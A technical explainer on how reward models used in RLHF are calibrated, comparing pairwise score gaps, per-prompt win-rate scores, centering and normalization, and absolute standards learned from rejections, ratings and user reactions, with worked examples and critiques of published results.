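Suppose response A gets a rating of 7 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, while response B gets a 6 or a 4 with equal probability. A wins whenever it gets a 7 and half of the time when it gets a 5, so its probability of winning is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the annotator's preferred response wins. When developers need a single score for each response, they use its average rating, which is 6.2 for A and 5 for B.

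The formula counts a tie as a loss for both responses. If two responses each have a distribution spread evenly over the nine ratings, each has only a 44% probability of beating the other. If the model gives both a 7 with certainty, each has zero probability of winning. The result can therefore be well below a true preference rate unless ties count as half a win.

A second version, called region flooding tuning, adds labels that mark responses as bad, normal or good, and trains the model to rate them 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Qwen2.5 32B language model was 26.7% without tuning, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% with the quality labels. The authors computed these errors by grouping the ratings into the same three tiers and checking them against labels verified by GPT-4o and people. The errors therefore measure whether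 the model assigns responses to the right quality tier, so it is unsurprising that training on those tiers reduced them. They don't measure how often people would prefer one response to another, and the authors did not report a Bradley-Terry model's error for comparison.

### Putting bounds on the probability

A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly split, or that the reward model was trained on too little similar data to predict their preference. *RewardUQ* compares methods meant to distinguish these cases by giving each score r an uncertainty u. The lowest and highest plausible scores are then r − βu and r + βu, where a larger β gives a wider range. The highest plausible probability that response A is preferred to response B comes from A's highest score and B's lowest, and the lowest plausible probability comes from the reverse.

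If A scores 2.0 ± 0.3 and B scores 0.5 ± 0.2, the gap is 1.5 and plausibly lies between 1.0 and 2.0. The model then predicts an 82% probability that A is preferred, with bounds of 73% and 88%.

One method trains 20 small networks on top of the same language model and uses the standard deviation of their scores as u. Each network minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus two penalties. The first keeps its weights near their random starting values, so that the networks stay different. The second is Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty, which limits differences in prompt offset between networks. Without it, one network might give two responses scores of 3 and 1, while another gives them 7 and 5. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the scores for each response have a standard deviation of 2.8. With β = 2, the value used in the comparison, the bounds on the probability would run from almost 0%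 to almost 100%, even though both networks imply the same probability.

*RewardUQ* also measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside the bounds. Across training datasets and model sizes, this error was typically below 0.04 on RewardBench, and the ECE was typically below 0.10. Bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error, so *RewardUQ* also gives credit to methods whose plausible score ranges did not overlap when the model ranked the responses correctly. No method was best in every setting, and the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that left the language model unchanged did better when it had already learned to score responses.

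### How well calibrated reward models are

Anthropic's plots from 2022 compare score gaps with crowdworkers' choices, so they bear directly on the first view, although they are old. They show a close match with the logistic curve.

Thies and colleagues examined newer models, taking nearly all the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct, which leaves one correct response out of four on each prompt. To get probabilities for four responses, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists:

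P(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)).

(The paper's appendix prints the formula with the scores instead of their exponentials. If the authors used this version, the results would depend on the prompt offset.) They then pooled the predictions for all four positions and all prompts, sorted them into ten bins, and calculated the ECE.

The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and for "Focus", which tests whether a response addresses the question, and weaker for mathematics and precise instructions. As with pairs, a reward model can have a low ECE without being good, since one that gave every response a 25% chance would have an ECE of zero.

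RewardBench 2 also records only which answer is correct. If 70% of people prefer the correct answer to a particular wrong one, then under the first view a model should predict 70% for that pair. Such a model would appear underconfident on a benchmark that always counts the correct answer as the winner. The original RewardBench, which *RewardUQ* used, likewise has one chosen response per pair. Results on these benchmarks are therefore good evidence about whether a model's confidence predicts when it will pick the benchmark's answer, but only indirect evidence about preference rates.

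### Errors that cancel across prompts

Even with many votes per pair, a benchmark's average could hide large errors. Suppose a reward model predicts that people will agree with its choice 75% of the time, both on a set of factual prompts and on an equally large set of creative ones. People actually agree 95% of the time on the factual prompts and 55% on the creative ones. The average is 75%, so the pooled error is zero, although every prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

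No correction based on the gap alone can fix this. A 75% prediction means a gap of 1.10 on both kinds of prompt, so any single temperature or isotonic curve gives both the same new probability. The factual prompts need a temperature of 0.37 and the creative ones 5.5, but the best temperature for the pooled data is 1, which changes nothing. The pooled result also depends on the mix of prompts. If 90% of a product's users ask for creative writing, people will agree with the model's 75% predictions 59% of the time.

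Thies and colleagues explain such cancellations with a hierarchy of calibration notions that differ in how many cases they average together. The strictest, full-rank calibration, requires that among all cases with the same predicted distribution over rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. It implies calibration on pairs and on the top-ranked items, but neither of these implies the other or full-rank calibration.

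In one example, all six rankings of three items are equally likely. A model gives probability 1/3 to the ranking 1, 2, 3 and to its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model correctly gives each item a 50% chance of ranking above any other, because its errors cancel. But it gives item 2 a 17% chance of coming first, when the true figure is 33%. A model calibrated on pairs can therefore still give the wrong probability that a response is the best of several.

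The factual and creative prompts would pass even the strictest test in this hierarchy. With only two responses, the full prediction is 75% for one ranking and 25% for the other on both kinds of prompt, so the test still averages them together. Catching the error requires grouping the cases by something other than the prediction, such as the type of prompt:

P(first response preferred | prediction = p, type of prompt) = p.

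Calibration by group needs a list of prompt types chosen in advance and enough judgements for each. Estimating a 75% preference rate to within five percentage points takes about 290 judgements. With 20 types of prompt and five ranges of predicted probability, that comes to about 29,000, all from outside the training data. Fitting a separate temperature for each type takes fewer judgements, because one number covers all five ranges, but it assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape. Errors can still cancel within a type, for instance between limericks and film scripts.

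Halpern and colleagues set the strictest target by requiring the predicted rate to match the share of annotators who prefer that response on every pair. Checking this takes repeated votes on the same pair, and having only a few votes exaggerates the error. If the true rate is 80% and four people vote, a perfect prediction will have an average squared error of 0.04 against their vote share, the same as a prediction that is 20 points off when the vote share is exact. A new prompt has no votes, so a developer would need a second model to predict the right temperature from the text, and would have to test that model on held-out prompts.

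## Ranking each response against other responses to the same prompt

A reward model can rank responses correctly even when its score gaps predict the wrong preference rates. The second view of calibration uses only that ranking. It replaces a response's raw score with its standing among other responses to the same prompt, such as the percentage of them it outscores.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, take the other responses from the reference policy. A response's win-rate score is the share of the reference policy's responses that it outscores, with a tie counting as half a win:

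C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ · P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)),

where z is a random response to prompt x from the reference policy. The score runs from 0 to 1 on every prompt.

### Two prompts with ten reference responses each

In the earlier example, prompt A had responses scoring 6 and 5, and prompt B had responses scoring 1 and −1. Suppose a developer now samples ten responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and the reward model scores them as follows:

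| Prompt | Scores of the ten reference responses |
|---|---|
| A | 3.2, 4.1, 4.6, 5.2, 5.5, 5.8, 6.3, 6.7, 7.1, 7.5 |
| B | −4.0, −3.1, −2.6, −2.2, −1.7, −1.3, −0.8, −0.4, 0.3, 1.8 |

For prompt A, the response that scored 6 beats six of the ten reference responses, so its win-rate score is 0.6. The response that scored 5 beats three, so it gets 0.3. For prompt B, the responses that scored 1 and −1 get 0.9 and 0.6. B's weaker response now has the same win-rate score as A's stronger one, although its raw score is seven points lower.

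### Why the raw scale drops out

Adding 6 to every score for prompt B, as in the earlier example, raises the two candidates' scores and the reference scores equally. The candidates still beat nine and six of the ten reference responses, so the prompt offset doesn't affect their win-rate scores.

Applying any strictly increasing function m to the reward scores, not just adding an offset, leaves the win-rate score unchanged, even if m differs from prompt to prompt. This is because m(r(x, y)) is greater than m(r(x, z)) exactly when r(x, y) is greater than r(x, z), so every comparison keeps the same winner. Examples include doubling the scores, cubing them or dividing them by a temperature. An overconfident reward model and a perfectly calibrated one therefore give identical win-rate scores if they rank the responses identically.

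If the reference policy never produces ties, the win-rate scores of its own responses also have the same distribution on every prompt, uniform between 0 and 1. If a response has a win-rate score of 0.7, then by definition a new response from the reference policy has a 70% chance of getting a lower reward. Those are the cases in which the new response's own win-rate score is below 0.7. The same reasoning works for any number u between 0 and 1, so P(C ≤ u) = u, where C is the new response's win-rate score.

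When responses tie, win-rate scores are no longer uniformly distributed. Suppose the reference policy gives the same right answer to an arithmetic question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and the reward model scores the right one higher. The only possible scores are then 0.7 and 0.2. The average over the policy's responses is still 0.5, as it is for any prompt.

The normalising term Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy normally takes too much computation to calculate, but a known score distribution can make it easy. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses essentially the same score, whose uniform distribution makes Z equal to β(e^(1/β) − 1) on every prompt. With Z known, a developer can train the policy on single scored responses instead of pairs.

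### Training a policy on the win-rate score

The training method in *InfAlign* has four steps:

1. Sample K responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. During training, give each new response the share of those K responses that it outscores.
3. Apply a transformation Φ to that share, chosen to suit the way the finished model will produce its answers.
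4. Train the policy to maximise the transformed score minus the usual KL penalty.

If the finished model will write only one response per prompt, the third step is unnecessary. The policy's win rate against the reference policy is the chance that the reward model scores a random response from the policy higher than a random response from the reference policy. The average win-rate score of the policy's responses equals this win rate. Maximising the average win-rate score minus the KL penalty is therefore the same as maximising the win rate minus the KL penalty, and no other reward could do better at that objective.

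The uniform distribution makes the win rate easy to calculate. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy beats the reference policy 90% of the time, whatever the prompt, the reference policy or the reward model. With β = 0.5, it wins 66% of the time. With raw scores, the win rate would vary from prompt to prompt, depending on how widely the scores were spread.

When best-of-n sampling will be used, the policy should be trained to produce occasional excellent responses, even at the risk of more poor ones, because best-of-n discards poor responses and they do little harm. A response with win-rate score C is selected only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability C^(n−1) if those samples come from the reference policy. With n = 4, a response scoring 0.5 is selected 12.5% of the time, and a response scoring 0.9 is selected 73% of the time.

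Balashankar and colleagues derive an equation for the best transformation. This transformation depends on the distribution of the trained policy's scores, which depends on the transformation, so they solve the equation by iteration. A simple exponential worked almost as well, with Φ(u) = e^(5u) for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4. Under e^(10u), moving from 0.9 to 1.0 increases Φ about 55 times as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.6.

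In the opposite case, worst-of-n, an attacker requests many responses and uses the most harmful. For this, the team used Φ(u) = −e^(−10u), which puts nearly all the weight on improving the worst responses. Because win-rate scores are uniformly distributed for any reference policy, the team could compare transformations by calculation on a toy model whose "responses" are numbers between 0 and 1, without training a language model for each.

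### Rank plots and measured gains

*InfAlign* reports that reward models are "typically miscalibrated". It tests this on ten prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, sampling 100 responses to each from the reference policy and plotting each response's score against its rank. A calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal. For most prompts the points were far from it, and the distance varied between prompts.

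These plots involve no human votes, so they don't show whether the reward model predicts preference rates. Even if every score gap matched the true preference rate exactly, the points for a prompt whose scores follow a bell curve would miss the diagonal, because those scores are closer together near the middle than at the ends. The plots do show that raw scores are a poor substitute for ranks.

The training experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. The team built both the policy and the reward model on Google's PaLM-2 S and trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared their method with PPO on raw scores and with IPO, BOND and BonBon, three methods designed to maximise win rate. BOND and BonBon train a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling.

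When each model wrote one response, the new method had higher win rates than the alternatives at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best alternatives on summaries. Compared with the best alternative, the exponential transformation improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates by up to 5% on harmlessness.

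The judge in all these comparisons was a larger reward model, built on PaLM-2 M and trained on the same kinds of human preference data. It agreed with the human labels 76% to 78% of the time, about as often as human raters agree with one another. A separate judge is a better test than the reward model used in training, but if the labels favour longer responses, for example, both models could learn the same bias. The comparisons don't show how large the gains would be with human judges.

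Sampling adds to training time. The team used K = 100 and estimates that calibration took about 29% of the total. This matches 100 forward passes per prompt for calibration and the equivalent of 240 for training (80 epochs, each using as much compute as three forward passes). With ten epochs instead of 80, the same sampling would take 77% of the total.

Using fewer samples makes the score less precise. With K = 100 samples, there is at least a 95% chance that no response's estimated win-rate score is off by more than 0.14. With K = 10, that bound rises to 0.43. Errors for a single response are usually smaller. If the true score is 0.6, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.15 with 10.

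### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

A simpler use of the same samples is reference centering, which subtracts the mean score of the reference responses:

centred score = r(x, y) − mean of r(x, z₁), …, r(x, z_m).

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) used such a baseline in reinforcement learning, with reference responses sampled in advance from the initial model. Centering removes the prompt offset because the offset appears in both terms. It doesn't change the gaps between responses, so unlike the win-rate score, it keeps whatever the reward model has learned about the strength of a preference, along with any overconfidence. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled the reference responses separately from the candidates, so that no candidate affected its own baseline. They also found that centering made pooled selection worse,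 so the prompt's average score may have been worth keeping.

Group normalization also divides by the spread of the scores. It is part of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and *Part I* (2025) gives the resulting training signal as

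normalised score = (r(x, yᵢ) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

This removes both the offset and the scale, so scores of 3.0 and 3.1 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 3 and 13. The training signal no longer distinguishes a small difference from a large one. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator in case all the scores are nearly equal, and that the quality of the signal depends on the group's size and diversity.

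Lambert points out that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, dividing by the spread also gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If five of ten answers are correct, each correct answer gets a normalised score of 1. If only one of ten is correct, it gets 3.

GRPO draws its group from the policy in training, whereas the win-rate score uses a fixed reference policy. A group's normalised scores always average zero, however good the policy becomes, while the average win-rate score rises from 0.5 as the policy improves. Balashankar and colleagues compared their method with a version of GRPO that drew its groups from a fixed policy, also with 100 responses per prompt. The two had similar win rates for single responses, but the exponential transformation did better for best-of-4.

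### Using the predicted chance of beating a reference

The win-rate score counts a response as a full winner whether it outscores a reference response by 0.01 or by 10. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) instead averages the Bradley-Terry probabilities:

average predicted preference = mean of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, zⱼ)) over the reference responses zⱼ.

A narrow lead now counts as little more than half a win. Here are the four responses from the example under each method, using the ten reference responses for the mean and the spread:

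| Response | Raw score | Win-rate score | Centred score | Centred and divided by spread | Average predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| A, second | 5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.46 | 0.39 |
| B, first | 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.48 | 0.84 |
| B, second | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

All four methods rank B's first response highest. A's first response and B's second tie under two of the methods, and the other two rank them in opposite orders. If the reward model's score gaps match real preference rates, the last column estimates how often people would prefer the response to a random reference response. If the gaps are too wide, those estimates are wrong, but the win-rate score is unaffected.

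An earlier method compares each response with one chosen standard. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response with score r_ref(x), and train on the log of that probability:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The logarithm comes from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(u/β). With β = 1, that factor is the probability that the response is good.

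This log-sigmoid transformation reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. If the reference policy writes both equally often, the optimal policy for the raw scores writes the second about ten times as often as the first. The optimal policy for the transformed scores writes it only 1.01 times as often.

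For harmlessness, the team used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response. For helpfulness, it set r_ref(x) to the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores, estimated from 64 samples per prompt. Policies trained on the transformed scores beat those trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM-2 model prompted as a judge.

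Neither half of the method worked alone. Centering alone didn't change the results, as expected, because an offset doesn't change the optimal policy. Using the log-sigmoid without centering made the results worse, because the curve flattens above zero, which is only useful if zero is a meaningful reference point. A's raw scores of 6 and 5 would become −0.002 and −0.007, almost erasing the difference between them, while B's 1 and −1 would become −0.31 and −1.31.

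The transformation also helps when combining several reward models. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. The sums of their raw scores are equal. The transformed sums correspond to the products of the probabilities, 0.81 and 0.45, so the first, more balanced response ranks higher. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given prompt and response.

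### Predicting the offset without new samples

Sampling reference responses for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so some researchers predict the offset from the prompt instead. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses prompts that ask for a particular format. If the training data compares essays only with essays and advertisements only with advertisements, the reward model can favour one format wherever it appears. In one example, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase, but the reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) higher than an actual advertisement (−3.15).

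Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model, C(x), which the model computes at the last word of the prompt. Training adds a penalty for each pair:

penalty = η · [(r(x, preferred) − C(x))² + (r(x, rejected) − C(x))²].

The penalty trains C(x) to approximate the average score for the prompt, and the developer subtracts C(x) from the scores before reinforcement learning. As a side effect, the penalty pulls the two scores together, because it equals η times half the squared gap between them even when C(x) is exactly halfway. Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty doesn't do this, because it depends only on the sum of the scores.

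After this training, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76, which is the right order. Subtracting C(x) cannot have caused the reversal, because the model computes C(x) before it reads the response, so it subtracts the same number from both scores. The penalty must have caused the reversal by changing the rest of the network.

This method had mixed results. On a benchmark for reward models, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.7% to 74.0%, while accuracy on safety and reasoning rose by about three points each. A policy trained with the corrected scores improved from 29.5 to 31.6 on DROP, a reading test, but fell from 3.09 to 2.98 on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. A version that also corrected for response length reached 3.67 on MT-Bench.

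Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested how well a prompt predicts the average score of a language model's responses. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models, scored them with three reward models, and fitted a linear model to predict the average score from an embedding of the prompt. On held-out prompts, the predictions explained between 22% and 59% of the variance in average scores. Within a single category such as maths, the predictions generally explained less of the variance, and in a few cases they were worse than guessing the category's average for every prompt.

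The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the offset, so it does not guarantee that a prompt's average score is predictable. The team suggests that reward models may learn a common scale because they see many prompts with only a few responses each, or because refusals get low scores whatever the prompt, but describes this as speculation. For centering, the predictions only partly replace sampling. If they explain half of the variance in average scores, subtracting them leaves the other half.

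The team used its predictions to route each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score after a deduction for cost. The prompt's offset doesn't affect this choice, because all the candidate models answer the same prompt.

### What a win-rate score of 0.9 means

A win-rate score of 0.9 means that the reward model scores the response above 90% of the reference policy's responses to that prompt. This probability differs from the preference rate in the first view. If a response outscores every reference response by 0.1, its win-rate score is 1, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would prefer it only 52% of the time.

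The reward model's errors also affect the score. If the reward model overrates long responses, a long response will beat more of the reference responses than it should. Drawing 1,000 reference responses instead of 100 will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the inflation.

The same response can get a different win-rate score when the reference policy changes. Suppose a stronger reference policy produces ten responses to prompt B that each score two points higher than those in the table. The win rate of the response with a raw score of 1 then drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and that of the response with a raw score of −1 drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Teams that use different reference policies or sampling settings therefore cannot compare their win-rate scores directly.

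A high win-rate score also does not mean that a response is good. If all ten reference responses to a proof problem are wrong, an eleventh wrong proof gets a score of 1 if the reward model rates it slightly above the others. On an easy question with ten excellent reference responses, a correct and clear answer might get 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 would keep about 30% of the reference policy's responses to each prompt, whether they were all excellent or all useless.

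## Anchoring scores to an absolute standard of quality

Under the third view of calibration, a score should show whether a response is good enough, on a scale that holds for every prompt. A win-rate score can't show this. Choices between responses to the same prompt don't contain the information, so developers need other data. The three main options are to let annotators reject every response, to collect ratings or user reactions to single responses, or to ask people to compare responses to different prompts.

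### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee add an outside option to the usual choice, so an annotator who likes none of the responses can reject them all. They adapt a model of choice by the economist Daniel McFadden. Each response has a fixed value s(x, y), and rejecting everything has a value t(x), which is the standard that a response to prompt x has to meet. Each annotator perceives these values with some random noise and picks whichever option looks best. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which also yields the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

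P(choose yᵢ) = exp(s(x, yᵢ)) / [exp(t(x)) + Σⱼ exp(s(x, yⱼ))].

Now define the score as r(x, y) = s(x, y) − t(x), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(t(x)):

P(choose yᵢ) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ))],

P(reject all) = 1 / [1 + Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ))].

Dividing the first probability by the second leaves exp(r(x, yᵢ)), so

r(x, yᵢ) = log [P(choose yᵢ) / P(reject all)].

The score is the log-odds of accepting the response over rejecting everything. At zero, annotators are equally likely to do either.

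Suppose two responses score 1.2 and −0.3. Their exponentials are 3.32 and 0.74, and the outside option adds 1, for a total of 5.06. After rounding, the model predicts that 66% of annotators will choose the first response, 15% will choose the second and 20% will reject both. Subtracting 2 from both scores changes these shares to 29%, 6% and 65%. Among annotators who choose a response, 82% pick the first in either case, so ordinary pairwise data could not distinguish the two sets of scores. The prompt offset can be determined from the rejection rate, which differs between them.

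Training maximises the probability of the choices that annotators made. The mix of choices has to stay as it was collected, because discarding some of the rejections to balance the dataset would shift the scores. Discarding half of them would raise every score by log 2, or 0.69. A response that should score −0.3 would then score 0.39 and count as acceptable.

The formula can underestimate how often annotators reject every response when the responses are alike. It predicts that annotators shown a single response that scores −0.3 will reject it 57% of the time. If they see ten near-copies of it, the formula predicts that they will reject all ten only 12% of the time, because it treats each copy as an independent chance of finding an acceptable response. Real annotators who dislike one copy would probably dislike the others. Rho and Lee consider independence a tolerable approximation when all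 the responses answer one prompt, but responses sampled from the same model are often similar.

### Testing the outside option on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their method with simulated annotators. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier to score each continuation from −1 to 1. To simulate each choice, they added Gumbel noise to the values of two continuations and an outside option worth 0, then picked the option with the highest total. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

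In best-of-n sampling, drawing more responses improves the average quality of the winner, but also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response. As n rose from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable responses that won and scored above zero rose from 104 to 210.

The proposed remedy splits the 32 samples into two batches of 16. The system draws the first batch and stops if the best response's score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it draws the second batch and checks the best of all 32. If that score doesn't exceed the threshold either, the system can decline to answer or pass the question to a person.

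For applications where reliability matters most, the threshold rises with the number of samples. The team first found hard prompts, for which the reward model rated very few responses acceptable. Let F(τ) be the share of responses to those prompts that score at or below τ. The threshold τₙ for n samples solves

F(τₙ)ⁿ = F(0),

so the best of n responses is no more likely to pass than a single response was to score above zero. If 97% of responses to hard prompts score below zero, for example, the threshold for 16 samples is the 99.8th percentile of their scores. In the experiment, the thresholds were 0.599 for 16 samples and 0.748 for 32. For applications where speed matters most, the threshold stays at zero.

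| Method | Unacceptable responses accepted | Acceptable responses rejected | Share of acceptable responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of 0 | 210 | 74 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 548 | 65.7% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of 0 | 225 | 73 | 95.4% |

(The full counts add up to 2,000 for each method, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts.)

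The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, but it also made the system reject about a third of the acceptable responses. It accepted 147 fewer bad responses and rejected 474 more good ones, a trade-off that may be worthwhile for a medical chatbot but not for a summariser. With the threshold at zero, stopping early reduced the average time by more than 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

All three methods used the same reward model, so the 70% drop measures the effect of a stricter threshold. It doesn't show how much the outside option improves on a Bradley-Terry model with a carefully chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, the system still accepted 54% of the unacceptable responses that reached it. These were the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidates, so they included many that the reward model had overrated.

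### A zero that moves with the prompt

The simulation also gave the outside option the same value on every prompt, but people are unlikely to be so consistent. Rho and Lee expect annotators to set a higher standard for a factual question, which requires precision, than for a creative prompt, where small errors matter less. Their model lets t(x) differ between prompts, but the score then measures quality relative to each prompt's standard.

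Suppose annotators accept factual answers above 6 on a common scale of quality, and limericks above 3. A factual answer of quality 7 and a limerick of quality 4 both score 1, because each is one point above its threshold, although the factual answer is three points better on the common scale. A chatbot needs this kind of score to decide whether to show a response. A team that wants the highest-quality examples from a mixed pool may need a different score, because this one favours prompts on which annotators accept lower quality.

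The standard also depends on the annotators' instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset whose annotators could mark "Neither response is valid". The guidelines reserved this option for egregious failures, such as two wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore. A model trained on such rejections would place its zero far lower than one whose annotators could reject anything mediocre. The team excluded these judgements from training, so they did not affect where its reward models placed zero.

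### Training on ratings

Ratings attach a number to each response directly. In HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang and colleagues extended, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. After removing outliers, the developers averaged the remaining ratings. A regression reward model then learns to predict the average by minimising

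loss = (r(x, y) − average rating)².

Shifting all of a prompt's scores away from its ratings raises this loss, so the ratings determine the prompt offset.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this reduces accuracy by collecting pairwise preferences for the same responses and training both kinds of reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the RewardBench benchmark, the regression model scored 93.0, a standard Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and a Bradley-Terry model that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. With matched data, the model trained on ratings ordered responses about as well as the models trained on preferences.

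The team built its most accurate model, which scored 94.1 on the benchmark, by training it on ratings, then on preferences, and then extrapolating the change in its weights. However, the scores it gave the benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was about as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one. The model had started from a scale of 0 to 4, but the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so the second stage did not keep them on that scale. A team that wants an absolute threshold would have to keep the ratings in the final stage of training or refit the scores afterwards.

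Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data because these models can be used with an absolute threshold, whereas Bradley-Terry models can only select the best responses to each prompt. They call the regression scores well calibrated, by which they mean that scores typically stay between 0 and 4 and each value has a real-world meaning. The equivalent of pair calibration for ratings would be a stronger property, because it would require responses with a predicted rating of 3 to receive an average rating of 3 from people.

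Raters can use the same scale differently. A strict rater might give 2 to responses that a lenient rater would give 3. If the strict rater judges the answers to prompt A and the lenient one judges those to prompt B, B's answers will look a point better than they should relative to A's. Choices between two responses largely avoid this problem, because one person's strictness applies to both responses and cancels, just as the prompt offset does. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of three raters still has a standard deviation of 0.29.

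A five-point scale also hides small differences. In HelpSteer2, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating. The raw preferences were noisy too, scoring 0.489 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing outliers and the pairs on which annotators disagreed most or had no clear preference raised this to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. Dropping near-ties makes agreement easier, so the higher figure doesn't show that preferences are inherently more reliable than ratings.

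### Learning from users' reactions

Ratings are expensive to collect, but chatbot users react to responses for free. A user who replies "This is wrong" has judged one response without comparing it with another. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such reactions in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The team used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort reactions into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It then recovered some positive examples from the neutral group by looking for messages on the same topic as a nearby message with positive feedback. Dropping the remaining neutral cases left about 186,000 responses on four levels, from 1 (rejection) to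 4 (satisfaction).

WildReward learns from these levels through ordinal regression, which uses their order without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each response, the model estimates three probabilities, pₖ = P(level > k), for k = 1, 2 and 3. The loss adds up the errors on the three yes-or-no questions:

loss = −Σₖ log(pₖ if the true level is above k, otherwise 1 − pₖ).

The score is the expected level:

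r(x, y) = 1 + p₁ + p₂ + p₃.

If the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The loss is 0.72 if the true level is 3, and 3.32 if it is 1. Training makes no assumption about the distance between levels, but the score gives the step from rejection to correction the same weight as the step from engagement to satisfaction.

The 8-billion-parameter version of the trained model was 69.7% accurate on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. The best of eight other reward models reached 62.8%. On RewardBench, the model scored 86.0, and seven of the eight scored higher.

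Peng and colleagues measured calibration on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench. They fitted Platt scaling to the score gaps on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half. WildReward had an expected calibration error of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. This test doesn't measure comparability across prompts, because score gaps don't depend on the offset. The result is also weak evidence that absolute labels produce better gaps than preferences do, because Wang and colleagues classify ArmoRM as a regression model too.

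A second test did compare responses across prompts. The team took held-out WildChat conversations, labelled the reactions as positive or negative, and checked about 1,000 by hand. Two authors removed cases in which a complaint reflected personal taste instead of a bad response, which left 948. The team then measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen response with positive feedback scores higher than a randomly chosen one with negative feedback. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The two responses usually answer different prompts, so arbitrary offsets between prompts lower the AUC. WildReward had a clearly higher AUC than the conventional reward models.

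WildReward also had a large advantage because the test came from the same source as its training data, and the same language model had interpreted the users' reactions in both with nearly the same procedure. The other reward models had to predict WildChat users' satisfaction without having been trained on it. Some prompts may also attract more complaints than others, whatever the response, and WildReward could have learned which ones. The result shows that a model can learn a common scale from absolute labels for one population of users. A fairer test of the general claim would use ratings from another source, or compare WildReward with a Bradley-Terry model also trained on WildChat responses.

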